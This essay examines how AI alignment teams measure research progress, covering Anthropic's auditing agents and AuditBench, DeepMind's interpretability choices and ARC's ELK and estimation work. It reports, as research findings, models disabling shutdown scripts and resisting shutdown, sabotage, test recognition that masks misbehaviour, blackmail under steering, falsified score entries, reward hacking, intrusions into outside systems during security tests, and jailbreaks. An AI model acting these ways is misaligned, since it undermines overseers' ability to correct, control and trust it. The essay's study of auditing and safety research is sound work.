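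He argued that alignment research pays for its lack of such a metric in four ways:

- The field is hard to grow, because newcomers can't tell what to work on.
- Nobody can tell which approaches are paying off and deserve more investment.
- A few senior people end up guiding everyone else. Their time is limited, they disagree with one another, and they may be wrong.
- A team can't easily tell whether its own project is going well, and may have to wait until it has published a paper to see how people receive it.

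The last cost is especially serious for someone managing a team, because most of the feedback arrives when the work is over.

Marks did not think the metric was ready. Anthropic had only one good test model for open-ended audits and had used it both to develop the agent and to test it, which he called "a massive no-no". The hardest part of an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, so researchers who know the answer can easily nudge the agent towards it when they write its instructions. He also expected the tests to need regular changes as AI developed.

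### Making a vague aim testable

Marks's main example is model diffing, which means comparing two versions of a model, such as those before and after a stage of training. He thinks most researchers in this area would say that they want to find out how two models differ, and that they test a technique by applying it to some models and seeing whether the results seem to track real differences. A manager can't use this test to choose between two techniques or to decide when to stop.

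Marks wants researchers to build a tool for an auditing agent and count it as working if the agent succeeds more often at a specific task. One such task is discovering that a model trained to write insecure code has become misaligned much more broadly. Researchers already know this can happen, so the task has a correct answer.

Suppose a manager has two diffing tools and runs the agent 40 times with each, as well as 40 times with neither.

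| What the agent can use | Runs in which it discovers the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model and a search of its training data | 12 of 40 |
| The same, plus tool A | 14 of 40 |
| The same, plus tool B | 27 of 40 |

Chance could easily explain tool A's two extra successes, but it would very rarely produce tool B's fifteen. Without the first row for comparison, tool A's 14 successes might look like evidence that it works. The manager can fund tool B, and tool A's developers can read the failed runs to see whether the agent misunderstood the tool or never used it. These results apply to only one kind of misalignment in one model.

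### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. In his view, great advances bring new concepts that nobody can score against the old ones. He argued that it would have been about as hard to predict which unsolved problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to come up with the theory. He also thinks alignment is such a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers have pursued scores instead of deep explanations of how AI systems think.

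Ngo believes bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and he sees most of Marks's four costs as signs of a healthy field. He thinks junior researchers should feel unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that they should disagree about which approaches are promising and pursue the ones they favor. He also thinks great researchers can judge their own work, and that those who can't should probably make that the main skill they learn.

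Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was proposing one particular metric after a lot of thought about auditing, not asking people to invent metrics in general. He also argued that a good way to show an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He thought Ngo's argument counted against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it involved a number. He asked what was wrong with auditing success as a metric, and Ngo's comments don't really answer that.

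Another commenter defended Marks by citing Thomas Kwa's argument that alignment is mainly an engineering goal. The commenter added that people have to rely more on senior figures when research is hard to verify, so making research easier to verify also makes it easier to disagree with those figures.

History supports Ngo's view of large advances. For example, the test that ended DARPA's first speech programme favoured a system without the statistical approach that later came to dominate the field. That is a good reason not to use an auditing score to judge the pair who have a new definition of hidden aims, since their definition might show that current audits look for the wrong thing. It is a much weaker reason to stop a team that builds diffing tools from using the score. And letting everyone pursue the approach they favour doesn't help a manager who can fund only one.

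### What the test models can stand for

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, thought the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would differ too much from dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding a secret aim, so an auditor can often expose them just by watching how they behave in many situations. Researchers could therefore raise the score by getting better at a method that Greenblatt doesn't expect to work on the systems that worry him most. He also suspected that some tools would help AI agents much more than people, who can make up for a missing tool by working harder.

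Fabien Roger, also of Anthropic, thought building good model organisms was the hardest and most important part. He expected most methods to work on a given test model either nearly always or hardly ever. He therefore wanted researchers to look for test models on which every existing method fails, and then for techniques that obviously work on them. He thought a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% mattered far less. In research on making AI more capable, small gains often add up, and a gain on one benchmark usually carries over to others. Roger thought auditing might instead advance through separate tricks that each work on some kinds of flaw.

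Marks agreed that test models are hard to build. He estimated that the one in the 2025 game had taken 8 to 12 person-months, about 30% of which probably went into developing and testing a way to train models on artificial documents. He guessed that, with that method available, another model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, 56 of them would take one person 7 to 14 years. He still thought agents were necessary, because they let a single researcher run the game several times during a project to see whether the work was going well.

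### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models by automating much of the work and planting simpler flaws. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which made four models for each behaviour.

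An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The ability to write the start of the model's reply | About 35% |
| The same, with a second AI writing many different openings | 51.6% |
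| A second AI that got the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that gave the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A version of the model pushed towards honesty by changing its internal activity | 22.3% |

Some tools that revealed useful evidence did little to help the agent or made it perform worse, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. The agent never gave the model raw text to continue in two thirds of the runs where it could, and the second AI helped by doing this for it. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. The gap supports Marks's view that it is worth testing with agents, because testing these tools without one would have overrated them. But current agents are far more capable than Haiku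 4.5 and may use the same tools better, so the ranking could already be out of date.

The results also support Roger's prediction that methods would work very unevenly. On one version of the model with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with each of two other tools. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool raised the overall success rate by more than 22 percentage points, but no tool raised it by more than about two points on the second group, which was the hardest quarter of the models. A manager should therefore ask for a separate score on the hardest models.

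Greenblatt's concern looks stronger after these results, since the three best tools all work by prompting the model in unusual ways. These tools might not work on a more capable model.

An agent's score can also differ from the result of the whole audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. With an agent's help, Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

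The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Doing the same would help a manager whose reward-hacking team reports only an average.

### How the flaw got into the model

Side effects of training can also reveal that a model is a test model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined a smaller set of AuditBench models trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. These models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, sometimes when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. Arcadia Alignment also found that many model organisms had become worse at following instructions. An AuditBench researcher replied that the benchmark's main results came from the larger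 Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak but agreed that the problem matters for testing audits.

A separate group of researchers replied that they had built a tool to exploit such leaks. It collects many completions from the model being audited and picks out those to which that model assigns a much higher probability than an ordinary model does. They reported that an auditor using it detected an average of 73% of the planted behaviours in AuditBench, more than with any other tool tested. By Marks's metric, this would be a large advance in auditing. The researchers are more cautious, because they don't expect future deceptive models to leak their training data in this way. Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is trying to cheat, and AI agents told to raise the score would probably find such shortcuts faster than people.

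In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military, and planted each quirk with seven different training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools that read a model's internal activity did much better on some versions than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk.

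The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, often made the quirk harder to find. Having a new model learn the quirk from another model's answers often had the same effect. One tool, an AI trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it second-hand. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that results from a single training method may not apply to any other model.

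Test models can also be unrealistically hard to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these small models and found that one simple interpretability tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge and ability to converse. A badly damaged model may be hard to read because of the damage rather than any concealment. They recommend checking that a test model has the planted flaw and that it still behaves much like the model it came from.

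How realistic a test model needs to be depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism*, a discussion of how researchers use such models, points out that a worst-case model doesn't have to be realistic if it is meant to show how hard a problem could get. A model meant to teach researchers about real failures has to resemble them. A manager should find out which kind a team has used before drawing conclusions from its score.

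### From planted flaws to natural ones

Marks wrote in 2025 that it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress in auditing came from model organisms. But when flaws are natural, nobody can tell what an audit has missed, which was also the difficulty with the pair's final exam. He suggested auditing models already in public use and checking the results against faults that users had discovered. An agent might, for example, look for reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, or for flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because of it.

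There is some evidence that success at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found unplanned ones in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions and tried several ways of getting honest answers. Giving the model raw text to continue was among the best methods, as it had been on AuditBench. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, although none got rid of every falsehood. But the researchers already knew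 which subjects the developers had trained the models to censor, and auditors usually have to discover what a model is hiding for themselves.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both kinds of flaw. They trained a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting the model to learn it more easily if it already had the tendency. The method separated models with planted flaws from similar models without them, including seven from AuditBench.

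Kane and colleagues then tried the method on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model. This is probably the most direct evidence so far that a method can work on both planted and natural flaws. However, an auditor has to guess the behaviour before using the method, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

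None of these studies ranks the same tools on both planted and natural flaws, a comparison a manager would need before relying on a benchmark. Researchers could make it using a few models whose natural flaws are well known, though they would still miss flaws that nobody has discovered. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A fourth incident turned up in August among transcripts the search had missed.

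The pair with a new definition of hidden aims no longer need to build much of their mid-term exam. Many AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, are habits more than aims. The model from the 2025 game suits the pair better because one objective explains all its habits. Anthropic released an open-source replication of that model in December 2025. Its hidden objective is public, so the pair should settle how their detector works before they try it. The manager could then ask them to test the detector on censored models. If it fails there, they will need to find out whether the definition is wrong or whether censorship is not the kind of hidden aim they mean.

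## Google DeepMind's interpretability team: ending one line of work and choosing the next

The best team in Anthropic's auditing game used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 trying to improve. The team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after testing them on a practical task, and in December it published the method it now uses to choose and stop projects.

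Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers internally, and people usually can't tell what any single number means. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each list as a mixture of a few features, chosen from many thousands, and then uses them to rebuild the list as closely as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can recognise.

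### The harmful-request test

Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations using a given number of features. New designs kept improving on this measure. But nobody had a list of the model's true features to check against, or knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders could ever help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already help with an easier one. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's safeguards. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts with four jailbreaks. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking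 for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

For comparison, the team used a simpler method called a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal list by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team expected the probe to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts, and expected a detector based on a few readable features to work better on new prompts. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

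| Detector | Prompts like the training ones | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the lists as the autoencoder rebuilt them | About 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The team had predicted the opposite. A single feature usually did even worse, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The last row suggests the autoencoders were losing information the detector needed.

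One commenter objected that the test was unfair, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept researchers want, while an autoencoder has to find concepts without labels. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they were no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should beat the probe. The autoencoders had also helped the probe, because the team learned from their features that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removed that clue before it could skew either method's results.

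The team changed direction because of several results, not only this one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent advantages of autoencoders with simpler methods on several tasks, including spotting bad data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored the paper, so it was not a fully independent check. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative. Other groups had poor results on different tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, clear wins should not be so hard to find.

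The team still thought the technique useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, and said they might return to it if someone made progress on its main flaws. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) released a new set of autoencoders for outsiders to use on its open Gemma models. Like DARPA when it ended a programme, the team had decided that the work no longer justified the resources it took, which is a lower standard than proving it worthless.

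Nanda and colleagues later thought they had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring reconstruction instead of usefulness. They felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make a model's activity readable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, supports their criticism of the reconstruction measure. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. A manager tracking only reconstruction would have thought the work was going fairly well.

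### From a distant goal to a task for today

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues, sets out how the team now picks problems. Researchers begin with a way their work could help make very capable AI safe. They then choose a "North Star", a nearer goal that would be a real step towards that, and a proxy task they can attempt on today's models. They ask whether success at the task would make them believe they were closer to the North Star, and whether people with their skills are the right ones to do it.

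The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Suppose the aim is to know how well aligned future models are, a nearer goal is to stop models behaving differently when they think someone is testing them, and the task is to suppress this in a current model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

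Nanda's team judges progress by comparing any elaborate method with the simplest ones that might work, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. After they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

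The same habit would improve the evidence from the reward-hacking team, whose score is now 88. Suppose that adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to cheat would have raised the score to 85. Then months of work have gained three points over that simple change, and the manager should know this before renewing the project.

When a project aims to explain something, the proxy task can be a prediction, and the team wants that prediction to be about what the model will do. For example, it considers the prediction "adding this pattern makes the model blackmail people more often" better evidence than the claim that a feature represents awareness of being tested. The team also warns about Goodhart's law, because a lie detector that picks up only thoughts like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

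Researchers who are exploring may choose their proxy task after they have found something. This is sensible, since they can't design a test for an idea they haven't had yet, but it makes fooling themselves easier. A team that tries twenty predictions and reports the one that came true has learned very little. The manager can ask the team to write down the prediction and then test it in a fresh experiment.

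Researchers get feedback from the task itself and from scheduled reviews. Every few days, they should stop to ask what the big idea is and whether they have found anything interesting. At the end of a fixed period, they should review the work again, ideally with someone outside the project.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes finding planted goals among its proxy tasks, so its advice to try simple methods first applies to the pair with a new definition of hidden aims. They should begin by asking the test models about their aims and reading the models' reasoning. If that finds every planted aim, they need test models whose aims are harder to find to show that their definition adds anything.

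### When to stop

The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and allows longer when experiments are slow. Researchers can follow their curiosity during that time, but they have to set its length in advance. If they have no proxy task by the end, the team recommends dropping the approach or extending it once, again for a fixed time. They can then spend two weeks on a different approach to the same problem. Anyone who has confirmed nothing interesting after several rounds should consider switching to projects that start from a task.

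Such a rule helps only if good ideas look promising early enough. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and it takes twelve weeks to find out whether an idea is good. After two weeks, one in ten of the bad ideas looks promising. The manager has 48 weeks and drops any idea that doesn't look promising after two.

| Policy | Ideas tried in 48 weeks | Good ideas found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No early check | 4 | 0.4 |
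| Early check, and 60% of good ideas look promising by then | About 14 | 0.8 |
| Early check, and 10% of good ideas look promising by then | 16 | 0.2 |

The check doubles the number of discoveries in the second row and halves it in the third. It makes no difference to the number when about a quarter of good ideas look promising early enough to pass. Perutz's successful work on haemoglobin, for example, would have failed the check for years. Google DeepMind supports its rule with case histories, but we can't work out that fraction from them because nobody knows which of the dropped ideas would have worked.

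Lindsey's team spent a month or two, without a clear goal, trying to work out what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. They had nothing practical to test until they found a pattern of activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way.

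Google DeepMind accepts this as an exception, on the grounds that Lindsey's team has unusually good research taste and is often the first to look inside a new model, where there is plenty to find. That makes the two-week rule mainly a safeguard for people who have not yet shown such taste. The rule is also less strict than it first appears, since the post later allows researchers to treat it as a check-in and continue if they see signs of progress. A manager who adopts it should decide beforehand what will count as a sign of progress, because researchers could otherwise find one in almost any project.

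### The case for full understanding

Four days after the team's post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the older goal of completely understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, which yields a few clues at a time and can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a very different model.

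Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress, but he would measure understanding directly. For example, researchers can identify the small circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour, switch off everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, components that each contain 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though they did this in small models they had trained from scratch to be easy to understand. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures proposed so far.

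*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a published talk by the computer scientist David Bau, compares practical interpretability to making spectacles in Venice around 1600. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, and the city's senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show distant ships. In Bau's first version of the story, Galileo then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking for years about whether the Earth moved, and Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version is a better guide for a manager because it describes someone with an important question and a new instrument that could help answer it.

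Richard Ngo objected to asking researchers how their work would prove useful within ten years, for much the same reasons he had opposed a progress metric for auditing. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's wider safety team, replied that most progress comes from more modest steps than the breakthroughs Ngo has in mind. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that a field can't keep separate measures of understanding and practical results, because the practical measure will "eat" the other.

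In July 2025, Nanda told an interviewer that the most ambitious vision was, in Wiblin's summary, "probably dead". The December post is more cautious. Its authors disagree about how much basic science the field needs, and they want some researchers to continue with it. They argue that there is probably too much curiosity-driven work already, because people drawn to interpretability tend to enjoy it, but they find it hard to tell whether too many people are doing the ambitious kind. They would also judge ambitious work by what it lets people do, which is the standard its defenders fear.

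### What both sides produced in 2026

Smith and colleagues had expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team has since helped deploy probes against misuse of Gemini. It has also built AI agents that report how a safety technique changes a model's behaviour, and several alignment projects at the company have used these agents. These are practical results, though Shah and Farquhar are describing their own group's work and give no figures for how much misuse the probes catch.

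The best evidence for curiosity-driven research came from Anthropic the same month. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a search inside a model for something like the thoughts that people can put into words, an idea borrowed from neuroscience. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then see which words were active while the model worked. When they asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" became active although nobody had written it. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

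The method also had practical uses. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the word "manipulation" became active as the model typed false figures into a score file. When the researchers switched off patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes threatened blackmail in a test it had always passed. But Lindsey's much simpler comparison of two prompts had already exposed misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, so the second example doesn't show that the deeper research was necessary.

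In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is persuaded by the main scientific claim, which he calls by far the most interesting. He treats the method's practical usefulness as a separate claim. He also reports that he and his colleagues reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

Bau and Ngo can fairly say that a team found something important by starting from a question about how models think. Nanda can point out that the researchers confirmed the finding with the kind of prediction he recommends, and that it was useful even without complete understanding. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so the discovery provides little evidence about whether the complete understanding Gao has in mind is possible.

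Shah and Farquhar believe the team's change of direction significantly influenced researchers elsewhere, which makes the warning about leaving ambitious work with too few resources more serious. If they are right, Nanda's argument that the field does too much curiosity-driven work is weaker than it was in 2025. A funder with ten interpretability projects could reserve two for full understanding and judge them by Gao's tests of circuits, so they wouldn't have to compete with work on probes on usefulness every few months.

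## The Alignment Research Center and MIRI: judging theoretical work

Leo Gao can at least test an explanation by switching off parts of a small network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two American non-profits, have spent years on problems for which nobody had such a test. Much of their work has been conceptual, so people have to judge it by argument. ARC, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, began by structuring the argument as a game. MIRI relied mainly on its senior staff's judgement and kept most of its results private.

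### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they rate highest.

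Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Such actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The problem is how to train an extra part, the reporter, to reveal this when people ask whether the diamond is really there.

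ARC's researchers work on the problem by playing two roles, a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder can object that the breaker's world makes no sense, or that training would produce the honest reporter after all. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose something new.

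The breaker can describe an unlikely world, but in that world the bad reporter must be plainly wrong about something simple, and the predictor must have the information needed to answer correctly.

In the first round, the builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. The breaker replies with a "human simulator", a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

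| Case | Is the diamond there? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| Later: the system swaps in a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so the builder can't be sure which one the training will produce.

In the second round, the builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will be penalized.

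The breaker answers with a reporter that checks for all 100. This reporter does as well in training as the honest one, because the operator can use only tricks that people can think of. But a more capable AI system might exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the reporter would miss that trick.

Christiano and colleagues go through two more rounds of proposal and objection. In the first, AI assistants teach people the missing physics, but that might take far more computing than training the guard did. In the second, people adopt whatever description of the world best predicts the videos, but that description might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

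ARC insists on the worst case because a method that depends on people outwitting AI systems could fail with little warning soon after the systems overtake them. The worst case is also quicker to study, since researchers can use simple imagined examples instead of waiting for experiments.

This method is better for giving feedback than for judging progress. A researcher can learn in an afternoon exactly how an idea fails. But a proposal may survive only because the breaker didn't think of the right counterexample, and a series of failed proposals doesn't show whether the builder is getting closer to a solution. ARC's standard may also rule out methods that would work well on the systems companies build.

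The pair with a new definition of hidden aims could use the game straight away. A colleague could try to describe a model that has a hidden aim but doesn't meet the definition, or one that meets the definition but has no hidden aim.

### The prize contest

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that this suited newcomers because they only had to make one move and answer one countermove, rather than solve an enormous open problem. The ELK report gave them several examples of both.

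ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The contest showed that outsiders could contribute to a very abstract problem if somebody explained the rules well. It didn't produce a solution, and nobody won the largest sum on offer. ARC's own researchers had to judge every entry, so the prizes are evidence of what ARC found useful, which may differ from what brought the problem closer to a solution.

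In the original report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that a year's work would bring them much closer either to solving the problem or to understanding why it was so difficult. Almost any year of serious work would achieve one of these, so this was not much use as a milestone.

### Research that an employee could not explain

ARC then changed its approach and tried to explain why a network behaves as it does. Mathematicians often predict a result without proving it by assuming that things are unrelated unless they have a reason to think otherwise. For example, they can give a short argument of this kind for expecting infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments, so that a computer could search for one that explained a neural network's behaviour. If the vault's videos normally look good because the diamond is there,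 ARC could then use that explanation to detect a video that looked good for some other reason.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it could deal with "empirical regularities", facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But if researchers can also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, they have explained nothing that matters. Matolcsi came to think that how to handle these regularities was the central question, and that ARC was avoiding it because nobody knew how to start. A colleague at first defended leaving it for later, then agreed that any realistic use of the research would need an answer.

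Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write up its plans for the public. He kept putting it off because he could never present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture, and he left without having done it. If a full-time researcher couldn't state the plan to their satisfaction after a year, outsiders had little chance of finding its mistakes. A manager can easily check for this problem by asking a junior team member to explain the plan to the senior members.

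### A target that others can check

ARC found a more specific goal in 2025. *Competing with sampling*, a progress update, begins with the question of how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. The obvious way to find out is sampling: running the system on random inputs and counting the catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens once in 10^18 runs, this would take around 10^18 runs. But if researchers can tell from the system's structure that a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, they can estimate the three chances separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them.

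ARC conjectures that such a method exists for every type of network. According to its "matching sampling principle", an algorithm given a good explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. For example, if a network answers yes half the time, 10,000 random runs will typically estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point. ARC's algorithm would have to match that accuracy in the time those runs take. The explanation it uses can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters.

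The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it may never treat untested inputs as similar to tested ones by default. If a system behaves well on 100 inputs, the algorithm can count those 100, but it needs a structural reason to extend the result to other inputs. The restriction matters because a deceptive system might behave well on everything people test.

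Before this, according to *Competing with sampling*, ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". Now it could check a method on a small case by experiment or proof. By late 2025 it had an algorithm that competed with sampling at estimating how often a random point lies on the right side of every plane in a random set, using methods that *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* later described. It also had an algorithm and a proof sketch for networks with random weights, and part of a solution for networks with a single trained layer.

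ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) opened some of this work to anyone. Contestants use limited compute to estimate the average output of random networks with eight hidden layers, for at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's own methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper. A computer can score the entries by their mean squared error, whereas in 2022 ARC had to read and judge every proposal. ARC will also give a prize for its favourite idea, a sensible precaution against rewarding only the score. It warns that contestants could cheat the tool that measures how much compute they use.

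A good score would still leave some way to go on alignment, because networks with random weights haven't learned anything and so have no aims to hide. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer goes through the whole plan and gives his opinion of each part.

| Part of the plan | Winer's assessment |
|---|---|
| Estimating how random networks behave | Often far better than sampling |
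| Finding the structure that training adds | Half-baked, with no non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | Little work so far, but now a series of specific technical questions |
| Deciding what behaviour to train for | The most neglected part |
| Noticing when a system looks good for the wrong reason | Mostly on the back burner, and he can't say how it would work |

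Winer adds that good small examples of structure would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". This is much more useful to a manager than the 2022 milestone. But noticing when a system looks good for the wrong reason is close to the diamond problem ARC began with. ARC's researchers have made their work easier to check partly by postponing that problem.

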